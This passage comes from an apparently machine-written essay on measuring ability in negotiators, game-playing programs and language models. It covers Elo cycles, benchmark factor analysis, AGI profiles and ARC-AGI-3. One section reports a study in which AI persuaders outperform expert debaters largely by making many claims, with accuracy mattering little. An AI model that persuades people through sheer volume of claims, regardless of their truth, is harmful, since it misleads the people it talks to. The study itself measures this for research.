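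The Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation* reports that highly intelligent students created more value but claimed slightly less of it, so intelligence had no significant net effect on how well they did. If a clever negotiator finds a deal that is better for both sides but her counterpart takes most of the gain, her ability appears in her partner effect, not her actor effect. An evaluator who looked only at her own profits would miss it. *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, a later meta-analysis by Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, found that cognitive ability did predict negotiation outcomes on several measures. It combines many studies, so it is better evidence than one sample of MBA students, who probably differ less in ability than the general population.

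To measure relationship effects, researchers need the same pair to repeat the same negotiation, but people remember what happened the first time. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, solved this problem by recruiting 124 pairs of twins at a festival in Twinsburg, Ohio. According to WashU's *Twin peeks* (2018), two sellers and two buyers bargained over fictional furniture in one tent while their twins held the same negotiations in another. If Ida does unusually well against Raj, and her twin does unusually well against Raj's twin, the pairing is a likely reason.

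The pairing explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. For subjective results, such as how satisfied people felt, individual differences explained more than twice as much as the pairing did. Twins aren't perfect copies, but their differences should make the effect of the pairing look smaller than it is.

The two studies don't directly conflict, since relationship effects could account for much of the 54% that the 2008 study left unexplained. The tasks also differed. In the twins' task, one side's gain was the other's loss, while the MBA students could also create value. Both studies suggest that some people negotiate better than others, but that results against one or two counterparts are a poor guide to who those people are.

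### When no single ranking fits

Relationship effects can also make a ranking impossible. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, all three win half their games and get the same Elo rating. The ratings then predict a 50% chance of winning for each player in every match, when the true chances are 70% and 30%.

If a second copy of B joins the pool, A plays B, which it usually beats, twice as often as it plays C, which it usually loses to. A's rating then settles about 35 points above B's and 70 above C's. With ten copies of B, A's rating rises to about 218 points above C's without any change in how A plays. Elo then predicts that A will beat C 78% of the time, although A still loses 70% of those games.

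*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) identified both problems and found a real cycle among Go programs. One version of DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second beat a rival program, Zen, every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings based on eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three matches.

Their remedy splits a results table into a ranked part and a cyclic part. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and C beats A 59% of the time. The first step is to convert each win rate into the Elo lead that would produce it, which gives leads of about 240, 240 and 60 points. The second is to average each player's leads over the whole pool, counting zero for a match against itself. A averages (240 − 60)/3 = 60, B averages 0 and C averages −60. These averages form the ranking, and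 whatever they fail to predict is the cyclic part:

| Match | Measured lead | Ranked part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| B over C | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| C over A | 60 | −120 | 180 |

A is the best player on average, but the cycle is three times as large as the gap between neighbours in the ranking. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) notes that every such table has exactly one split of this kind, so two evaluators with the same table will get the same answer. The cyclic part resembles the relationship effect in negotiation because both depend on who meets whom.

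Balduzzi and colleagues added a cyclic term to the Elo ratings of the Go programs, and the new ratings gave the right favourite in all three matches. But ratings with more adjustable numbers usually fit a table of results better, so this doesn't show how well these ratings would predict new games.

A table of win rates can have a large cyclic part without containing a cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Elo predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. Suppose A actually wins 90% of those games. The order A, B, C is still right, but the split counts the mismatch as cyclic. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games often have a clear order but win rates that don't add up as Elo assumes. Evaluators should check the table for actual cycles before they give up on a ranking.

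Balduzzi and colleagues deal with copies by a method called Nash averaging, which uses a game where two people each secretly choose a player to compete for them. In the 70% cycle, the safest plan is to choose A, B or C with equal probability. Each player's score is its expected result against this mixture, so A, B and C tie. Ten copies of B would share B's one-third probability, so adding them would not change the scores.

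The method avoids one arbitrary choice but makes another by giving weight only to players that a careful chooser might pick and ignoring weak ones. That suits someone who expects to face the toughest opponents, but a shop hiring a salesperson to serve ordinary customers would learn more from average results with them.

### Cycles at different levels of skill

If cycles are common, we need to know which parts of a ranking they disturb. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues studied nine games in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). For most of them, they generated about 1,000 players by running search programs at different strengths and with different random seeds, including some programs that tried to lose. They then sorted the players into groups. The first contained the players in the safest mixture, the second contained those in the safest mixture of the remaining players, and so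 on. A large group means that many players counter one another and none is clearly best.

In games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board, the groups were largest in the middle of the skill range and small at the bottom and top, so a plot with skill on the vertical axis looks like a spinning top. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that mid-level players have distinct styles with exploitable weaknesses, while the strongest players have few weaknesses. The order of two players in the middle of a ranking may therefore depend heavily on which other players are included, and the gap between the middle and the top is more reliable.

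The pattern did not appear in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. The groups kept growing as skill increased, because an opponent can beat any predictable division. Bluffing games also reward unpredictability, so cycles may remain important at high skill levels in those games too. The spinning top may not describe negotiation, since Czarnecki and colleagues studied only two-player games in which one side's win is the other's loss.

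### AI systems against expert persuaders

In 2022 Meta reported that its AI program Cicero had played 40 anonymous online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and placed in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. It combined a language model with a separate planner that chose its moves, so we can't tell from the score alone how much its messages to other players helped.

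*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) is a much larger study that tested conversation alone. In four experiments, AI systems and human experts tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a randomly assigned persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

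The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinion by about 13 points, more than any human group:

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
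| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their deficit against the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the improvement in their own persuasiveness could have been due to chance.

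The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. With the limits in place, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, give or take about 1.7 points. Whether the AI is the better persuader therefore depends on whether speed counts as an ability or a resource, the question that divided Yudkowsky from Legg and Hutter. A campaign that wants to change minds has no reason to limit its AI this way.

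Speed seems to matter because it lets a persuader make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation, but it also held among the human groups. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants were barely more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. Success at persuasion is therefore poor evidence that a persuader knows the subject.

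Individual persuaders within each human group differed little. The typical spread was about 0.7 points, and none of the 318 individual estimates exceeded the AI's average. If the random recruits varied by the same amount, the best tenth of them would beat the average recruit by only about 1.2 points. The tournament's top performers beat the random recruits by 2.5 points, so practice and higher pay probably helped too. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated separate effects for persuaders and participants, but not for particular pairings, so some persuaders may have been especially effective with certain participants without the estimates showing it.

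In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI clearly did better, but it is less certain that it was more than three times as effective, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. It is also easier to persuade someone to give part of a £1 bonus than to make monthly payments from their bank account.

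### Language models at poker and Werewolf

Only the persuader is trying to win in persuasion, whereas every player is in poker and Werewolf. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* announced in February 2026 that both games would join chess on Game Arena, a public platform where language models play each other. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) explains that in Werewolf, the villagers, who are the majority, must work out which few players are secretly werewolves, while the werewolves know who is who. Players win by lying well or by noticing, for example, that someone's votes don't match what they have said.

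According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in every ranking at the time. Chess is the closest of these games to a test of pure reasoning, so the models that were best at reasoning were also best at deception. If ten models took part and the three rankings were unrelated, the chance that the top two models in chess would also be the top two in both other games would be about 1 in 2,000.

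This is decent evidence that the games have something in common, but that could be general ability or something narrower, such as training on games. Google developed both the Gemini models and the platform, so an independent tournament would be more convincing. The agreement also covers only two closely related models, not the order of the rest.

A poker contest from another organiser had a different winner. *AI Poker Tournament Results*, by SweetSoftPillow, reports that nine models in PokerBattle.ai started with $100,000 each and played 3,799 hands. OpenAI's o3 came first with $136,691, ahead of the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $133,641 and Grok with $128,796, while Llama 4 lost all its money.

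The gap between first and second place is too small to show that o3 plays better poker than Claude. Human players' results have a standard deviation of roughly 100 big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. If the same was true of the models, luck would typically move a total by about 616 big blinds over 3,799 hands. With a $20 big blind, that is about $12,000, or four times the gap.

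The three leaders' profits add up to $99,128, almost exactly what Llama 4 lost. They may not have won the money directly from Llama, but one very weak player can supply most of the profit at a table. As with the copies of B, the ranking may then partly measure how well the others exploited that player.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* runs a larger contest, with 17 models playing 20,000 hands at tables of ten. If the models share the seats equally, each plays about 11,800 hands. Under the same assumption about luck, two models' win rates would have to differ by about 26 big blinds per 100 hands for the difference to stand out clearly from chance. That many hands may be enough to identify terrible players, but not to rank good ones.

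As with the trading agents, there are too few models and too much luck to compare a poker ranking reliably with a reasoning benchmark. A correlation of 0.5 across all 17 models would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.8. So neither a low correlation nor a model coming top in both would show whether social skill is separate from reasoning.

Chess has less luck, and Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a system in which every pair of models plays over a hundred matches. A full table of results would let anyone check for cycles. Werewolf needs a more complicated design because bad teammates can make a good villager lose. Organisers would have to rotate teammates and roles, and report werewolf and villager results separately, since a model may be good at lying but bad at spotting lies. They should also count how often a model loses because it breaks the game's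 format, which is a real weakness but not a failure to deceive.

### Reputation, presence and repeated dealings

Text contests between strangers leave out much of what makes people successful in social life. Canvassers normally ask for money in person, but Hackenburg and colleagues had them type, so the results can't show how an AI would compare with a canvasser on a doorstep. Being there in person may matter less than expected, though, since other studies they cite found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

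Reputation affects a negotiation before anyone speaks. Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, points out that people choose whom to negotiate with, whereas experimenters assign partners. Someone known for fair dealing may get better offers, and someone famous may get a hearing that a stranger wouldn't, even if the fame began with early luck, as in the music experiments. Removing reputation makes a contest a cleaner test of skill in conversation, but it also removes the rewards for having treated people well in the past.

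The effects of a single conversation can fade, too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A second request for donations to Save the Children, about four and a half months after the first, showed no lasting effect from either the AI or the humans. Someone who persuades people for a living may depend more on whether people are willing to talk to them again than on winning the first conversation.

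Researchers can measure part of this by asking negotiators whether they would work with the same partner again. *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical* did this with students and found that preferences for future partners can differ even when the economic results don't. Such preferences can be worth more than a better price. Suppose one negotiator earns $110 per deal and 60% of her partners return after each deal, while another earns $100 and 90% return. The first can expect 2.5 deals and $275 from each partner, and the second ten deals and $1,000. A contest of only one deal would rank the first negotiator higher, even though the second can expect to earn more over time.

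## Language models across many benchmarks

A language model can answer thousands of test questions in a day, while a negotiator may need weeks to complete ten deals. Evaluators have scored hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks, and researchers can analyse the results as psychologists analyse pupils' marks. If models that are good at science questions also tend to be good at programming and mathematics, their scores show a positive manifold, and a single number may summarise much of what each model can do.

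### From a table of scores to a factor

A factor analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Five invented models are enough to show the steps:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 80 |

Maths correlates with coding at 0.87 and with knowledge at 0.90, and coding correlates with knowledge at 0.92. If a single factor accounts for these correlations, each one is the product of two loadings, which makes the loadings about 0.92 for maths, 0.94 for coding and 0.98 for knowledge. Their squares average 0.90, so the factor explains 90% of the variation in the table.

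Each model then gets a factor score, a weighted combination of its results. Model C's factor score is higher than D's, although D scores 20 points higher in maths.

As with Spearman's school subjects, one factor can fit almost any three positive correlations. Ten benchmarks have 45 correlations, and a single factor has only ten loadings to reproduce them, so it can fail to fit. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis. They shuffle each column of the table separately, which removes any real link between the benchmarks, and repeat the analysis thousands of times. They keep a factor only if it explains more variance than its counterpart does in nearly all the shuffled tables.

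Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variation. The loadings were all high:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.94 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 0.93 |
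| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 0.92 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.88 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.87 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 0.86 |
| Terminal-Bench | Computer tasks carried out by typed commands | 0.83 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 0.83 |
| τ-Bench | Serving customers with the help of tools | 0.82 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions written by experts | 0.77 |

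In people, the general factor typically explains only 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores. If scores follow bell curves, the person with more general ability in a pair does better on a typical test about 73% of the time, compared with about 83% for two of these language models.

The factor still depends on the choice of tests. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning about new problems, in which people work out what is missing from a three-by-three grid of patterns. With pictures, people average 81%. GPT-5 got 28%, Gemini 3 Pro got 40%, and the best model, an open one from the Qwen family, got 49%. When the test used strings of characters instead of pictures, nine people averaged 43% on the multiple-choice version and GPT-5 got 54%.

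Scores on the picture version correlated at 0.09 with the models' average on 11 other benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise figure, and the true correlation could be as high as 0.7. But among these ten models, a model's place on the general factor was a poor guide to its score on this test, which psychologists value because it predicts so much else in people.

### One factor or three

Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) summarises two of them. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models, after removing redundant ones from a set of 3,862. They found a general factor that explained 66% of the variation, plus a narrower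 one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell's comprehension factor correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51, and correlated factors can share a higher-level general factor, as in Carroll's three-level model of human ability. Burnell's sample was also too small to settle how many factors there are. His three factors scored 0.70 on a common index of how well factors reproduce the data, where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

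Ilić and Gignac hoped to find the broad abilities of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that they preferred the term general *achievement* for language models, because the factor resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid ability.

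### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer asks whether the factor has changed over time. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025. More than half of the table is empty, because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers stop reporting scores on the older ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks. Among those models, the first principal component, which is closely related to the general factor, explained 90% of the variation.

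He then analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks and, where he had enough data, five:

| Release date | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 79% (3 models) | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | |

The paper's title refers to this rise and fall. According to Krakauer, developers at first used the same approach of larger networks and more data, which improved every ability together. Later, some concentrated on programming, tools or long chains of reasoning, and the abilities stopped improving together.

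The data are too limited to support much of this explanation, though it is reasonable. In Krakauer's parallel analysis of seven models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component reached 64% in about one shuffled table in twenty. Chance can produce even higher percentages with only four models, so the final 64% is almost no guide to the true figure. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor in this period.

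He is more confident about the fall from 92% to 77%, which he calls real. But with seven models, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.97. His tests found a general component in both periods, but that doesn't show that it was weaker in one than in the other.

Even a real fall might come from models nearing the top of the benchmarks rather than from specialisation. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, their scores differ less, so random error makes up more of the remaining differences. Suppose five benchmarks measure the same ability, each with a random error of 3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the benchmarks correlate at 0.96 and the first component explains 97% of the variation. If the standard deviation shrinks to 5 points, the correlation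 drops to 0.74 and the share to 79%, even though no model has specialised.

The same problem affects Krakauer's most surprising correlation. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had a correlation of only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, and he suggests that writing code and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. Only nine of his models had scores on all six benchmarks. If the 0.04 is based on about that many, the true value could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.7. MMLU-Pro is also the newer test, and most models recent enough to have taken it were already close to the maximum on HumanEval. The sample of 156 models provides much better evidence. Its loadings for MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test, imply a correlation of about 0.76.

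Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which a gain in one ability means a loss in another. When he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the component would produce this result even if there were no trade-offs. The component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so removing it is much like restating each score as a difference from the model's own average. Those differences must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this makes the expected average correlation −0.25.

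Three correlations were still positive, including those between hard mathematics and hard science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and short programming problems (0.53). This may reflect a real division between difficult reasoning and routine execution, but 19 models are too few to tell.

### Release date, size and shared training

Suppose a psychologist gave tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles to children aged 5 to 15 and ignored their ages. The older children would do better at everything, so a strong general factor would appear even if the three scores were unrelated among children of the same age. Release date and size, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), could also produce a general factor in language models' benchmark scores. If two benchmarks each correlate with size at 0.8 and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with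 each other at 0.64.

Krakauer checked the effect of release date by subtracting the average improvement over time from each benchmark's scores. Date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores. After he removed this trend, all ten correlations were still positive, but their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variation explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%. The tendency of newer models to do better at everything therefore accounts for part of the general factor, but not most of it.

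Kearns examined the role of model size using 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from logic puzzles to spotting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Model size predicted 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concluded that this factor, like the general ability reported by Ilić and Gignac, was mostly a stand-in for size.

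Kearns proposed a different model, in which a language model's size affects several capabilities, and these in turn affect its scores. Going from 90% to 95% halves a language model's errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them, so he stretched the percentage scale at both ends before looking for factors. The dominant factor then split into three. The first accounted for 41% of the shared variation and covered counting and simple formulas. The second accounted for 36% and covered sarcasm and judgements about causes, and the third accounted for 14% and covered keeping track of changes over many steps.

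But adjusting for size didn't cause the split. When Kearns stretched the scale without adjusting for size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. When he subtracted the effect of size from the original scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest component shrank by about a fifth. So models of the same size still differ in something that affects many tasks.

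Kearns's prediction test supports the same conclusion. He left out one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it from their scores on the other 18 tasks and the weaker models' scores on the missing one. Predictions from model size alone were worse on all 19 tasks, with an average error about three times as large. His method also had a smaller average error than an older one based on principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

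The three factors might also be levels of difficulty rather than kinds of ability. The first improves in fairly small models, the second in larger ones, and the third appears mainly in the largest. Scores on tasks that become possible at about the same model size will correlate even if the tasks have little else in common.

A model's size and date are easy to record, though many companies keep the size secret. Shared training is harder to correct for, because developers use overlapping text from the internet and know the popular benchmarks in advance. If a company prepares its models for all ten tests, all ten scores will rise together, and the preparation will look like general ability in a factor analysis.

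None of this matters much to someone choosing between a small old model and a large new one, because the factor predicts well regardless of what causes it. It matters more when the models are similar in size and age, or when the task is unlike any benchmark.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Factor analysis works best when every model has taken the same tests, which is rare because benchmarks quickly become too easy. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who have answered different questions. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score is

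$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and scores rise faster with capability when the slope is steeper. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and every slope is 1. Model P scores 73% on it, which gives P a capability of 1. P then scores 27% on a new benchmark, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 2. Model Q has taken only the new benchmark and scored 50%, which gives Q a capability of 2. The formula predicts that Q would score 88% on the old benchmark. P links the two benchmarks because it took both, much as an analyst who changes banks links two employers.

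As with Elo ratings, only differences between scores are meaningful. The index also assumes that a single capability explains a model's results on every benchmark. If Q had been trained for the new test, the prediction of 88% could be far too high.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch researcher Greg Burnham described a second dimension that the single number leaves out. He named it after Anthropic's Claude models because they scored high on it. High-scoring models were better than expected at tasks that require many steps with tools, but worse at interpreting images and at mathematics. The most likely reason one company's models cluster like this is what the company chose to train for, so the second dimension may reflect developers' priorities more than how abilities are related.

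### A profile of ten abilities

A profile reports several abilities separately instead of combining them. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use one to define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

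| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

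GPT-5's total score was a little over halfway to the standard of an educated adult, but its scores in each domain are more useful. It got 90% of the available points in the first four domains and 35% in the other six. It got none for storing long-term memories, which means learning something new and still knowing it later. Few jobs would suit a person with these scores, even if they were very good at mathematics.

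The definition lists tasks that anyone can use to examine a system, rather than a fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this makes it more robust than an automatic benchmark, but two examiners may choose different questions and award different points. The scores aren't meant to predict which jobs AI will take over, because the domains leave out specialised professional knowledge and physical skills.

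Weighting the domains equally also needs a justification. Hendrycks and colleagues do it to reward breadth, but nothing in the data supports treating hearing as exactly as important as reasoning. The domains come from research on people, and Ilić and Gignac did not find the same broad abilities in language models, which is a reason to doubt that the domains divide a machine's abilities correctly. The profile still works as a checklist of things an educated adult can do, because a machine that can't do one of them has a gap, even if its abilities are structured differently.

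### What an average hides

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the total rather than the domains. Adding up points lets a model make up for having no memory by being excellent at mathematics. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the *s* are the *n* domain scores and *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all the scores. With *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further it approaches the lowest score.

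Suppose one model scores 0.6 in nine domains and 0.1 in the tenth, while another scores 0.55 in all ten:

| Average | Nine scores of 0.6 and one of 0.1 | Ten scores of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (*p* = 1) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Both models have an ordinary average of 55%. Whether the ordinary average or the geometric mean is the right measure depends on the work. If each job needs one ability, and all ten are needed equally often, both models will succeed on 55% of jobs and the ordinary average is correct. If every job needs all ten, and each score is an independent chance of success, the chance of completing a job is the product of the scores, which is about 0.10% for the uneven model and 0.25% for the even one. The geometric mean ranks the models correctly in the second case because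 it is the tenth root of that product.

Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point higher than in the table above, and gets a geometric mean of 16%. That figure is almost entirely an artefact of how he handles a zero. GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, which makes the true geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces that score with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% instead, the result would have been about 39%. A score that can be 0%, 16% or 39% depending on this choice can't measure how close a system is to human ability.

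Fourati also considers raising the memory score from 0% to 30%, which would add 3 points to the ordinary average and lift the geometric mean to about 54%. His preferred measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He thinks this is more realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. But his measure and the benchmark use different scales, so there is no reason to expect their percentages to agree.

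His basic objection is still sound, because a reader who sees only the total can't know about the zero. But another average would hide different information. The simplest remedy is to publish all ten scores and let users decide which weaknesses matter for their work.

### Rating what each task demands

Averages can also hide differences within a single domain. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks at five levels of difficulty. One model solves every task at the two easiest levels, half at the middle level and none at the two hardest. Another solves half of the tasks at every level. Both score 50%, but only the first is reliable on easy tasks.

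Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should therefore look at the whole curve of success against difficulty. They define generality as 1 divided by the spread of a model's successes along that curve, so a model that succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and then fails is more general than one with scattered successes. By this formula, the first model above is about 1.9 times as general as the second. They add that evaluators don't need to assume a hidden quantity called intelligence produces the scores.

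The idea requires an agreed order of difficulty, and people and machines often find different things hard. Haznitrama and colleagues compared the two on a card-sorting test and on a search for tokens hidden in boxes. In the search, people made mistakes mostly because they forgot which boxes they had opened. They scored 0.98 out of 1 on average when they had a full record of their earlier moves. The models always had such a record, yet several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. The people largely agreed about which versions of the tests were harder, but of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had a similar order of difficulty. For the other eight, the order was unrelated to the human one or reversed.

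One way around this is to rate each task on several kinds of difficulty, as Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They described increasing levels of demand on 18 scales, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and several fields of knowledge. A language model then used these descriptions to rate thousands of questions from existing benchmarks. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

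A system with an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in legal knowledge would probably fail a contract question that demands level 2 reasoning and level 4 legal knowledge. It would have about an even chance of solving a puzzle that demands level 4 reasoning and no legal knowledge. A prediction based on an overall score would be the same for any two tasks of the same average difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues trained a program to use these ratings to predict success on individual questions. It did better on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks than programs that worked from the text of the questions. Predicting results on unfamiliar tasks is a stronger test than fitting factors to old scores, because the predictions can be wrong.

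The language model that assigns the ratings may misjudge what a question requires, and a question is much easier than its rating suggests for a system that saw it in training. The 18 scales also don't give an overall ranking of two systems unless one scores higher on every scale.

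## Games the player has never seen

A language model may have seen a benchmark's questions in training, just as a chess master has seen most openings. Neither has that advantage in a new game without instructions. Every player has to start by experimenting, and the evaluator can count how many moves each one needs. This is about as close as anyone has come to a direct test of general ability, although the results depend heavily on the players' prior experience.

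### Learned skill and bought skill

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, relative to prior knowledge and experience, so skill that comes from extra knowledge or practice supplied by developers is weak evidence of intelligence. *ARC-AGI Arcade*, by the software company Agno, shows how easily skill can be transferred between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a small Google model, scored 37.33 out of 100 on a set of puzzle games. When given notes written by GPT-5.6, it scored 96.42 and produced only a third as much text per game. The model was the same both times, so the notes must account for most of the gain. In Chollet's terms the notes are prior knowledge, so the second score is not evidence that the model learns quickly.

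A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. That seems right, since a judge who took thirty years to become wise is still wise. But how fast someone learns matters more than what they already know for predicting how they will do in a domain they have never tried.

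### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a benchmark of games based on this idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win. A model's instructions say only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to submit a move. The first level is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels combine several rules.

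The designers tried to use only knowledge that almost everyone has, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of a separate program for each.

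The foundation published 25 of the 135 games and keeps the other 110 private, including the 55 it uses for official scores. The public games are easier, and anyone can prepare for them. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

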